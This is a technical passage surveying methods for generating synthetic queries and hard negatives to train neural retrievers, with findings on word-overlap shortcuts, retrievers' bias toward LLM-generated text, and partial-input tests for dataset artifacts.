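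Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's queries became vague or contained false details when 80% of the key phrases were hidden. Those errors matter more when a reader is looking for one particular book than when the target is a counter-argument, which only has to be on the same theme.

Shortening raised the score at 80% masking from 28.30 to 44.80, although it cannot restore masked details. It probably helped by removing details that GPT-4 had invented. If so, the lower scores on WhatsThatBook were mostly due to false details, and low overlap had little effect.

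None of the eight new datasets significantly improved E5's recall@5 on a third collection, DORIS-MAE, which matches research questions to scientific abstracts. But E5's nDCG@10, which measures how well the top ten results are ranked, rose from 73.95 with Promptagator to 76.02 with paraphrasing and shortening. The best method also varied by model. On WhatsThatBook, SimCSE did best with paraphrasing and shortening (37.34, against 30.97 with Promptagator).

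These results show that the changes can help, but they don't establish that lower overlap was the reason. The new prompts also dropped Promptagator's eight example pairs, and shortening the queries changed their length and level of detail. The team gave an example of the lower overlap but didn't publish overlap scores for the datasets. They also don't describe a round-trip filter, which might have caught some of the false details.

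Leaving out the example pairs made the prompts cheaper. At GPT-4's prices at the time, a Promptagator dataset of 4,000 to 5,700 documents cost $400 to $600, while paraphrasing, the most expensive of the three changes, cost $100 to $200. Writing each query by hand took the team at least five minutes, which comes to about $5,000 per dataset at $15 an hour.

### Asking for harder questions

In *ReasonIR*, Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) left the document intact and changed the prompt. They told Llama 3.1 70B to think about background knowledge, common ways of solving problems and realistic situations before writing a difficult question. The question had to make sense to someone who had never read the document, so they prohibited references to the document's specific terms.

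Dull documents rarely lead to hard questions, so the team selected documents before generating queries. They took the collections from BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, and removed pages that a classifier rated low in educational value. They generated 100,521 hard queries from the remaining documents. They also trained their 8-billion-parameter retriever on 1.38 million public pairs and about 245,000 pairs in which the generator wrote both a very long query and its document.

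To measure difficulty, they sampled 100,000 examples of each kind and counted how often BM25 scored the negative above the positive, which is the reverse of the BM25 win rate. The hard queries were much more difficult than the other two kinds, while an ordinary embedding model could solve most of the public data. But a language model had written the hard queries' negatives to look relevant, which could raise the error rate even if the queries reused many words from their positive documents.

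The finished retriever scored 24.4 in nDCG@10 on BRIGHT's original questions, compared with 14.8 for BM25 and 20.9 for the best earlier embedding model in the comparison. When GPT-4 expanded each question before the search, the score rose to 29.9, and a reranker raised it to 36.9. To find out how much the hard queries contributed, the team trained on different mixtures:

| Training data | BRIGHT average, original questions |
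|---|---|
| Public pairs | 19.6 |
| Public pairs and hard queries | 20.9 |
| Public pairs and long queries | 23.2 |
| Public pairs, long queries and easy queries | 22.3 |
| Public pairs, long queries and hard queries | 24.4 |

The team used an ordinary prompt to generate the easy queries, but chose documents and wrote negatives the same way for both the easy and hard queries. The 2.1-point difference between the last two rows is therefore good evidence that how the generator writes queries matters.

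However, about 1.5 points of the 2.1-point gain came from two of BRIGHT's three theorem-based collections. When the team added hard queries to the public pairs alone, the average score on the other ten collections fell slightly, from 19.9 to 19.3. The prompt also asked for difficulty, realism and new wording at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from queries sharing fewer words with their documents.

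Comparisons with other retrievers also call for caution, because the hard queries were about documents from BRIGHT itself. The model was therefore trained on the same documents it later had to search. The model trained on easy queries had that advantage too, but most of the competing systems presumably did not.

Shao and colleagues set records in April 2025, but other systems have since scored higher. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists results on the original questions, including 27.2 for a general embedding model and 28.9 for a specialised retriever half the size of ReasonIR's.

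Complete search systems score far higher. *BRIGHT*'s public leaderboard also accepts systems that replace the question with a language model's reasoning. In *RAG Complexity Is a Bet Against the Model*, a post for the database company Tiger Data, Arye (2026) reports a score of 55.6 for a system in which Claude searches with keywords, embeddings and exact patterns. The system uses no fine-tuned retriever and, according to Arye, ranked second or third on the leaderboard in September 2026.

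A strong model that can reword a search and try again therefore makes up for many weaknesses in the retriever. But this process is slow, so training the retriever still matters for a search box that has to respond immediately.

### Writing documents for real queries

DocGen, a 2023 system by Askari and colleagues, starts from a real query and writes a document to match. The query keeps the searcher's own wording, which cannot be copied from the document because the document is written afterward. The method also covers questions whose answers are spread over several documents or missing from the collection.

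DocGen prompts a language model three times, with three worked examples each time. The model first expands the query into a full sentence, then puts square brackets around the important words, and finally writes a document. DocGen then removes weak pairs with a round-trip filter like Promptagator's, except that it uses a reranker. A second version, DocGen-RL, uses reinforcement learning to improve the choice of bracketed words, with the reranker's relevance score as the reward.

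Askari and colleagues also counted shared words on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. InPars queries averaged 6.78 words and shared 6.54 of them with their documents, while human queries averaged 9.15 words and shared 3.20. This is direct evidence that generated queries can copy far more than real ones do. But the generator was probably the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model from the paper's main tests, and stronger generators may copy less.

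DocGen's pairs shared 2.22 words, fewer than the human pairs. DocGen-RL's pairs shared 2.58, closer to the human figure, and trained better rerankers. The table shows nDCG@10 after each reranker reordered BM25's results.

| Training data for the reranker | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BM25 alone) | 0.329 | 0.633 | 0.651 |
| InPars | 0.337 | 0.627 | 0.653 |
| DocGen | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.693 |
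| DocGen-RL | 0.517 | 0.663 | 0.720 |
| Human-labelled pairs | 0.567 | 0.695 | 0.802 |

InPars and DocGen used the same small generator and the same type of filter, but DocGen still had an advantage in the comparison because it started from real training queries for each collection, while InPars had only documents. Those queries do not explain DocGen's whole lead, because it scored just 0.351 on Natural Questions without the expansion and highlighting steps. DocGen was also slower, taking 107 seconds in a timing test with the same generator, compared with 72 seconds for InPars.

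Generating the document from the query, rather than the query from the document, moves the risk of errors from the query to the document. The paper's main example starts with a query asking what converting a stereo signal to mono is called. The generated document wrongly describes this as converting a digital signal to an analogue one. It also repeats the main words of the expanded query, so writing the document second doesn't rule out copying.

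Askari and colleagues argue that false statements in the generated documents are unlikely to do harm, because a search system can only return real documents. That is reasonable when the model only has to find the right subject, but less convincing when it has to tell a correct answer from a nearly correct one, since it has learned to score false answers as relevant. The generated documents may also carry the generator's biases, which the team did not study.

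The bigger obstacle for many developers is needing real queries to start from. The library has none until it launches its search box. Queries borrowed from another collection would have human wording but be about the wrong subjects.

In *LIMRANK*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined simple MS MARCO questions with personas and had GPT-4o rewrite each as a more complicated question from daily life or a specialist field. A language model then described the material someone would need to answer the question, and wrote a passage from that description. The team used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to judge whether each passage was relevant, and discarded query-passage pairs where its judgment differed from the intended label.

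With 20,000 training examples from each source, a reranker trained on this data scored 28.0 on BRIGHT, and one trained on ReasonIR's data scored 25.6. On a scientific-paper search task, the two were almost level, at 60.1 and 60.4. The datasets differ in far more than direction, and Shao and colleagues designed ReasonIR's for a retriever. Still, the result suggests that the relevance check is worthwhile and shows that real queries can be useful when they come from elsewhere.

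### Describing what the document doesn't state

Abdalla and colleagues went further than rewording, because *OBLIQ-IR* is meant for searches about hidden properties of documents. Their generator first wrote a short description of the property, such as a tweet's attitude to a war or the method behind a mathematical proof. They then prompted it with the document and the description to write a query that avoided names and unusual words.

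The second prompt instructed the generator to write one of three things. For tweets, it was an abstract description of the tweet's hidden attitude. For maths and writing style, it was a request for other texts with the same structure. For congressional hearings, it was the hesitant recollection of someone who half remembers an exchange. Tweets that only reported news or stated an opinion openly had no hidden attitude to describe, so the first prompt instructed the generator to label them instead.

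The team then checked the queries for copied names and years. They found them in 1.7% of the tweet queries, 3.0% of the writing-style queries, 5.7% of the maths queries and 6.4% of the hearings queries. The official hearings queries had much lower coverage than the generated ones but contained copied names and years more often, at 9.8%. The generator evidently followed the ban on names but kept reusing ordinary words from the transcript.

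The audit may miss some copying. It recognises names by their capital letters, so it would not count a rare technical term in lower case as a leak. The second prompt also still contains the full document, so the generator can copy its wording. Passing on only the description would be stricter, but might lose details that identify the document.

The next table shows nDCG@10 on the official test queries. The third column is for a retriever trained without two later additions, and the last column is for one trained with them.

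| Task | BM25 | Best published system | Trained without the additions | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance of a tweet | 0.000 | 0.141 | 0.158 | 0.177 |
| Method of a maths problem | 0.022 | 0.161 | 0.148 | 0.171 |
| Writing style | 0.077 | 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.211 |
| Congressional hearings | 0.000 | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.281 |

The team added a language-model reranker, which it applied to every task except writing style, and 5,000 training pairs for style. Each pair came from two passages that a separate model, trained to recognise authors, had placed close together. Without these pairs, the retriever did poorly on style even though its generated queries had low overlap. A language model's description of how someone writes was apparently not specific enough for the retriever to learn from.

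On tweets and hearings, the retriever slightly outperformed the best published system, a GPT-5.2 agent, even without the additions. The agent takes 20 to 40 seconds per query, while the retriever takes about 0.05 seconds. For 70% of the hearings queries, the right passage was still missing from the top ten both before and after reranking.

It is hard to tell how much the two-step prompt contributed. Abdalla and colleagues chose its three forms knowing what kinds of query the benchmark contains, and they did not compare the prompt with a general request for a hard query. The starting model was also already a retriever built for reasoning tasks, and they give no scores for it before this training.

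### When relevance goes too

*FormBench* (2026), a benchmark for searching patents on formulations, provides a rare measurement of how retrieval scores change as overlap falls. GPT-4o rewrote 1,500 test queries in up to three rounds. The share of each query's vocabulary found in its source passage, weighted toward rare words, fell from 0.687 to 0.264. BM25's score dropped from 0.377 to 0.294 after one rewrite and to 0.085 at the lowest overlap, a total loss of 77%.

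The six neural retrievers lost between 43% and 52% of their scores. BM25's extra loss fits its dependence on exact words, but the neural models rely on them less, so something else probably contributed to their decline. The rewritten queries may have been vaguer or less accurate, or valid but harder. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right. If strong retrievers lose half their score after a rewrite, developers should read a sample of the queries before calling them challenging.

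The rewriting did not remove the word cue either. At the lowest overlap, the source passage still shared about twice as much of the query's weighted vocabulary as the hard negative (0.264 against 0.127), down from 2.4 times as much before rewriting.

Each remedy can make the query and document less relevant to each other. Masking does this when the generator fills the gaps with guesses. Paraphrasing is safer because the generator still has the whole document, but it leaves more wording to copy. DocGen uses a real query, but the document it generates may be wrong. A query written as an abstract description can fit too many documents.

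That last problem can be calculated. Suppose a share $s$ of the collection satisfies a query, and the training batch contains $n$ other documents that count as negatives. The chance that at least one of them is actually a good answer is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

In a batch of 320 pairs from one collection, $n$ is 319. If one document in 10,000 fits the query, the chance that at least one of the other 319 documents also fits is about 3%. If one in 100 fits, the chance is 96%, and the loss will usually penalize the retriever for a correct match. "Why is my pet unwell?" would cause this problem in a collection of veterinary pages, but the query about sushi probably would not.

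In an extreme test of pairs without relevance, Abdalla and colleagues also replaced the matching passages in the 5,000 style pairs with random ones and kept everything else the same. These pairs made up about 3% of the training data, but the score for writing style fell from 0.223 to 0.001 and the score for hearings from 0.187 to zero. The tweet and maths scores did not fall. Of the 512 style queries, 366 returned the same top document, and a developer can check for this repetition without relevance labels.

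Lower word overlap is not enough to show that a dataset is sound. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) filters generated queries for shared wording and also paraphrases them. It then treats BM25's low rate of ranking a correct passage first as proof that the queries share few words with their evidence. The rate for a comparison set of human questions was even lower, at 22.7%, which makes the claim more plausible. But BM25 would also fail on a query that was false or too vague.

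Besides counting overlap, *DocPC* uses a language model after generation to test whether the documents match each query, and people then review every query. Only 5.9% of the finished queries share no words with their documents' keywords, and 1.8% consist entirely of those keywords. This mixture is probably better than a dataset with no overlap, because real searchers sometimes know the right word.

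A developer can look for the turning point by making several small versions of a dataset and measuring overlap and relevance side by side. These numbers are invented:

| Key phrases masked | Average coverage | Queries the passage answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 97% |
| 40% | 60% | 96% |
| 60% | 45% | 94% |
| 80% | 25% | 70% |

If real queries average 45% coverage, the developer should stop at 60% masking, because 80% masking would make the queries less like real searches and leave three in ten without an answer. If real queries averaged 25% coverage, the developer would need a different method or a filter strong enough to remove the bad pairs.

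To fill in the last column, a person or a strong language model has to compare each query with its passage. This catches the query about a kitten that itches after eating prawns, but it may miss the one about an unwell pet, since the passage does describe an unwell cat. To catch vague queries, the developer can use a strong reranker to score the passage and its closest neighbours in the collection against the query. If several neighbours score as well as the passage, the query is too general. BM25 is unsuitable for this because it would reject the query about sushi along with the bad ones.

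Overshooting can also appear after training. On one of the three tasks in *RATIO*, the fine-tuned retriever's top ten results shared fewer words with the query than the correct answers did. The gap in Jaccard overlap was only 0.010 to 0.019, too small to prove that the retriever had learned to avoid shared words. A larger gap and falling scores on queries containing product codes or names would together be a reason to put some word-matching queries back into the training data.

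## Hard negatives and the new cues they can introduce

A developer can also break the overlap shortcut without changing the query, by training on wrong documents that share the query's words. One such hard negative can shift most of the learning from overlap to meaning, as the gradient calculation showed. Suitable documents are hard to get. Here are three candidates for the question "Which enzyme in raw fish destroys thiamine?"

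| Candidate negative | Coverage | What the retriever learns |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking raw fish destroys the enzyme that breaks down thiamine. | 5/5 | Shared words aren't enough |
| Thiaminase, an enzyme in raw fish, also destroys thiamine in mink. | 5/5 | A correct answer is wrong |
| Many cats enjoy fish as an occasional treat. | 1/5 | Almost nothing |

The passage about mink is a false negative, meaning a document that answers the query but counts as wrong in training.

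### Searching for negatives

Most developers mine hard negatives by searching the collection with BM25 or an embedding model. A better search is also more likely to return false negatives.

In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a cascade of language-model prompts to find false negatives in the BGE collection, which has 1.6 million query-passage pairs from many sources, and relabelled them as positives. This raised the nDCG@10 of two retrievers by 0.7 to 1.4 points on BEIR and by 1.7 to 1.8 points on AIR-Bench, a benchmark they had not trained for. Bad training data did enough harm that dropping 8 of the collection's 15 datasets also raised the BEIR score, by one point.

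*ARHN* (2026) describes a stricter check. An open language model extracts an answer from each candidate or returns "NO_ANSWER", then ranks the candidates by how directly they answer the query. Relabelling some candidates and discarding others worked more consistently than either step alone.

Cleaning can't help if the collection has no near misses. A small library, for example, may have one page about late fees and nothing similar. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) therefore combines mining with generation. GPT-4o compares 40 mined candidates with the positive and removes those that are about as complete and accurate. If fewer than 30 remain, a language model writes enough new ones to reach 30.

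### Writing them instead

An LLM can write hard negatives on request. *SyNeg* (2024) prompts the model for a chain of reasoning followed by three hard negatives in one reply. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) gives GPT-5 the query, the positive and a mined negative, and instructs it to keep the surface similarity but change the meaning.

Shao and colleagues generated negatives for *ReasonIR* because mining worked badly for queries that require reasoning. Existing retrievers do poorly on such queries, so their top results are not reliably near misses. Many documents can also help with a reasoning problem without stating the answer, which makes false negatives more likely. The generator also wrote each query from a single document, so another document in the collection might fit the query better.

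At first, the language model wrote the query and the negative together, which often produced short, easy negatives. Asking for the negative in a separate turn, after the model had the finished query and its positive document, fixed this, probably because the model could then fit the negative to a specific query and use a whole reply to write it. It's unclear how much this step improved the retriever, because the comparison between easy and hard queries used the same method for writing negatives for both.

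Generated negatives can also be false negatives. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang and colleagues list avoiding false negatives as one advantage of generation, but that depends on the generator following its instructions. A model told to stay close to the topic and reuse the query's words could easily write the passage about mink.

In *Syntriever* (Kim and Baek, 2025), a language model writes a positive passage for each query and then checks it for false statements. Passages that fail become hard negatives, which should be plausible but wrong. Kim and Baek report gains of up to 18.6% in nDCG@10 over earlier systems, but their retriever also learned from a language model's preferences between search results, so the gains don't come from the negatives alone. Another limitation is that the model checks its own passages.

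### Mined against generated negatives

Sinha (2025) compared the two approaches in *Don't Retrieve, Generate*. Sinha had four language models write five hard negatives per query for 10,000 MS MARCO examples, mined others with BM25 and with a neural ranking model, and then trained DistilBERT on each set. The table shows average nDCG@10 (0 to 1) on ten BEIR datasets.

| Source of the hard negatives | nDCG@10 |
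|---|---|
| Neural ranking model | 0.366 |
| BM25 | 0.359 |
| All four generators and BM25 | 0.343 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.314 |
| All four generators | 0.292 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 0.290 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 0.282 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.247 |

Mined negatives worked better than negatives generated by any model tested. Every mixture of the two scored lower on average than BM25 negatives alone.

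Larger generators did not reliably produce better negatives. The Qwen models give the cleanest comparison of size, and the larger one led by only 0.008. Phi-4's lead is doubtful because at least seven of its ten scores match those for the mixture of Phi-4 and BM25 to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

Sinha found that most cosine similarities between the generated negatives and the queries and positives were close to 1, while those for the mined negatives covered a much wider range. Sinha suggests that many generated negatives were nearly correct answers and that their lack of variety limited what the retriever could learn. That fits the scores, but Sinha did not test it, for example by retraining without the closest negatives.

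The ICLR 2026 version of *Don't Retrieve, Generate* reverses the conclusion of the April 2025 version, which reported that generated negatives did as well as mined ones. In the earlier version, a language model also wrote the queries, and the retrievers were E5 and GTE, which already had extensive search training. DistilBERT had no such training, so the choice of negatives probably affected it more.

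### When the source gives the answer away

Zhang and colleagues also found that simply adding generated negatives often makes a retriever worse, and identified two causes. First, a generator without a clear account of what the searcher needs tends to write generic or off-topic text, like the sentence about cats and treats. Second, the retriever learns to recognise which documents a model wrote. They changed both how the generator writes negatives and how the retriever trains on them, and the combination did better than mined negatives alone.

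Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, show mathematically why the source of a document can become a cue. Let $m$ be a document's content and $a$ its surface features, such as fluency, length or style. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be how often these occur among the positives and negatives for a query $q$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, contrastive training leads to the score

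$$s(q,d) = \log\frac{p_+(m \mid q)}{p_-(m \mid q)} + \log\frac{p_+(a \mid q,m)}{p_-(a \mid q,m)} + C(q)$$

where $C(q)$ is the same for every document. If positives and negatives with the same content have the same surface features, the middle term is $\log 1 = 0$. Otherwise the features help predict the label, and using them lowers the loss.

Suppose 60% of the library's generated negatives end with an offer of help from friendly staff, but only 6% of its real pages do, regardless of content. A document with that ending gets a log ratio of $\ln(0.06/0.60) = -2.3$, and one without it gets $\ln(0.94/0.40) = 0.9$. At a loss temperature of 0.02, the gap of 3.2 corresponds to a difference of 0.06 in cosine similarity, which is enough to change the order of close results. After launch, a real page with this ending would rank lower even if it answered the question.

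The direction of the bias depends on whether the LLM wrote the positives or the negatives. Generated negatives paired with human-written positives teach a retriever to avoid generated text. DocGen generates the positives, so it could teach a retriever to prefer generated text if its negatives are human-written.

### Retrievers that prefer generated text

Two 2026 studies examine why some retrievers rank generated passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Neither study is about generated hard negatives, but a retriever can learn any consistent difference between positives and negatives by the same mechanism, whoever wrote the documents.

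Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets in which each human-written passage has a version rewritten by a language model. They scored each retriever by the human-written passages' rank-weighted share of the top five places minus the generated passages' share, which gives a range from −1 (all generated) to 1 (all human-written). For five retrievers trained on labelled search data, all 70 scores were negative, although some were not statistically significant. Scores were mixed for general embedding models and for retrievers without such training. Fine-tuning Contriever, a retriever from the last group, on MS MARCO lowered its score on that collection from 0.280 to 0.012.

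MS MARCO's passages come from the web, so the positives aren't generated text. Huang and colleagues argue that the positives nevertheless resemble it, because annotators chose passages that read like good answers, while mined negatives come from a rougher pool. They tested this by training BERT retrievers with different negatives:

| Negatives in training | Source preference | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
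| Other queries' positives from the same batch | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Other queries' positives, chosen by BM25 | −0.023 | 0.478 |
| Same-batch positives plus one mined from the collection | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| One mined from the collection | −0.109 | 0.487 |

The most informative control used BM25 to select similarly worded negatives, but only from passages that answer some other query. The preference for generated text stayed as weak as with ordinary in-batch negatives, so where the negatives come from seems to matter more than whether they are selected for similar wording. However, negatives from the wider collection gave better rankings.

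Huang and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no retraining. They average the difference between the embeddings of generated and human-written versions of the same passages, which gives a direction $n$ of length 1. They then remove that direction from every passage embedding $v$:

$$v' = v - \langle v, n\rangle\, n$$

The correction left between 13% and 68% of the original preference across the five retrievers. It also reduced the preference in 23 of 25 tests with passages from a different generator. The paper doesn't report how the correction affected ranking quality, which matters because the same direction may carry useful information.

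Xion and Nejdl (2026) tracked the preference across different kinds of training in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. The table shows how often Contriever ranked each version of the correct passage first for questions from real Google searches.

| Training | Human-written version first | Generated version first |
|---|---|---|
| No labelled search data | 23.5% | 19.6% |
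| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Same collection, human-written passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Same collection, generated passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Training retrievers on human-written passages had produced a preference for human-written text, but training them on generated passages led to a preference for generated text in seven of eight cases, across four retrievers and two collections.

Training on MS MARCO also gave seven of eight, but some of those results are weak. One retriever's scores fell so far during that training that its preference on scientific claims is based on only about 9 human-written and 19 generated passages out of 300 queries. The studies' results also differ for training on Google questions. Huang and colleagues found that a retriever trained only on these questions preferred generated text on all 14 datasets, whereas Xion and Nejdl's retrievers came to prefer human-written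 text. This may be because Xion and Nejdl tested on the collection they had trained on, so their retrievers had already seen some of the human-written passages.

Nobody has yet identified the feature that these retrievers use. The usual hypothesis is fluency, because language models write predictable text and MS MARCO's positives are more predictable than the rest of its collection. But Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.021 to −0.033 between perplexity and retrieval score, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in score. Xion and Nejdl tested how often retrievers gave the higher score to the version that was more predictable by the retriever's own measure. The rate was close to chance, and for Contriever on scientific claims it was 42%.

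Length explains part of the preference, because the rewritten passages were usually shorter than the originals. When Huang and colleagues made the rewrites longer, the preference shrank but mostly remained. A developer who matches passages on fluency and length may therefore still leave a cue in the data.

### When one sentence predicts the label

Classification data can have the same fault. In natural language inference, a model classifies a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The label describes the relation between the two sentences, so it should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone.

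*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple classifier given only the hypothesis did well on standard human-written datasets, because crowd workers used similar tricks to write each kind of sentence. To contradict a photo caption, for example, they often wrote that somebody was asleep.

In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three language models the instructions that crowd workers had received for SNLI, one of those datasets. They checked 300 labels from each source by hand and trained BERT to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time.

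| Author of the hypotheses | Labels judged correct | Labels predicted from the hypothesis alone |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 92.7% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 86% |

GPT-4's data had the most accurate labels but also the strongest cue, which made it the easiest dataset to solve without reading the premise. A developer who compared the datasets only on label accuracy would have picked it.

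Much of the cue came from repetition. Given a premise about two women hiking, GPT-4 wrote that they were swimming in a pool, a phrase that appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Although each of these sentences is a valid contradiction, a classifier trained on them learns that swimming means "contradiction". Words from the prompt's examples, such as "someone" and "couch", also became strong clues to a label.

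In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a fuller version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found that a classifier could predict more than 60% of the labels in each generated dataset from just ten words, but barely beat guessing with ten words from the human-written data.

The cues also carry over between crowd workers and LLMs. A classifier trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses got 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on the crowd workers'. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain many of the same cues, more consistently. Testing a trained model on data from another generator may therefore not expose the shortcut. These generators date from 2023, and newer ones might leave different cues.

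### Testing with part of the input

The hypothesis-only classifier is an example of a partial-input test. The developer removes part of the input that the task requires, trains a classifier on the rest, and compares its accuracy on held-out examples with the accuracy expected from guessing. Like a high BM25 win rate, high accuracy shows only that a model could use a shortcut.

A hypothesis-only classifier has to be trained on the dataset to learn its cues. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about South-East Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29% for two large chat models, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and concludes that the data is robust against simple cues. But the models appear to have answered without training on the data. The scores are also F1, which averages performance over the labels. A model that always gives the same label scores about 17% on a balanced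 three-label set, so a low F1 may just mean that the models favoured one answer.

*JustLogic* (2025), a set of machine-generated logic questions, uses a different control, which can be run on a model that is already trained. It replaces each question's paragraph with one from another question, so a model that reasons correctly should always answer "uncertain". That answer matches the original label in 35% of cases. If the model gives the original answers much more often than that, it must be getting them from somewhere other than the paragraph.

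A developer can test retrieval data for these cues by hiding the queries. Suppose the library has 2,000 queries, each with one real help page and one generated negative. The developer trains a small classifier to tell real pages from negatives without the queries, then tests it on pages and negatives it hasn't seen. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no cue. If accuracy is 95%, a retriever could reject almost every negative without reading the query. Each help page has to be in either the training set or the test set, not both, because the same page may answer several queries and the classifier could memorise it.

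In-batch negatives pass this test automatically, since each one is also the positive for another query. Generated negatives could pass it too if the generator wrote a query for each of them, so that every passage served once as a positive and once as a negative. Rewriting the positives with the same generator would also even out the style, but the retriever would then train entirely on generated documents, which usually led to a preference for generated text in Xion and Nejdl's tests.

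A developer can also keep the examples and give less weight to those that the partial-input classifier solves easily. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) does this with a hypothesis-only model. Removing the weighting lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. But SNLI's test questions contain the same cues as its training data, so a model that relies on those cues can still score well, and examples without them would be a better test.

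A document-only classifier can't detect word overlap, because overlap exists only between a query and its document, so a developer who adds hard negatives also needs the BM25 win rate. If the win rate falls from 97% to 55% while the document-only classifier's accuracy rises from 50% to 95%, the negatives have replaced the word-overlap shortcut with one that is detectable from the documents alone.
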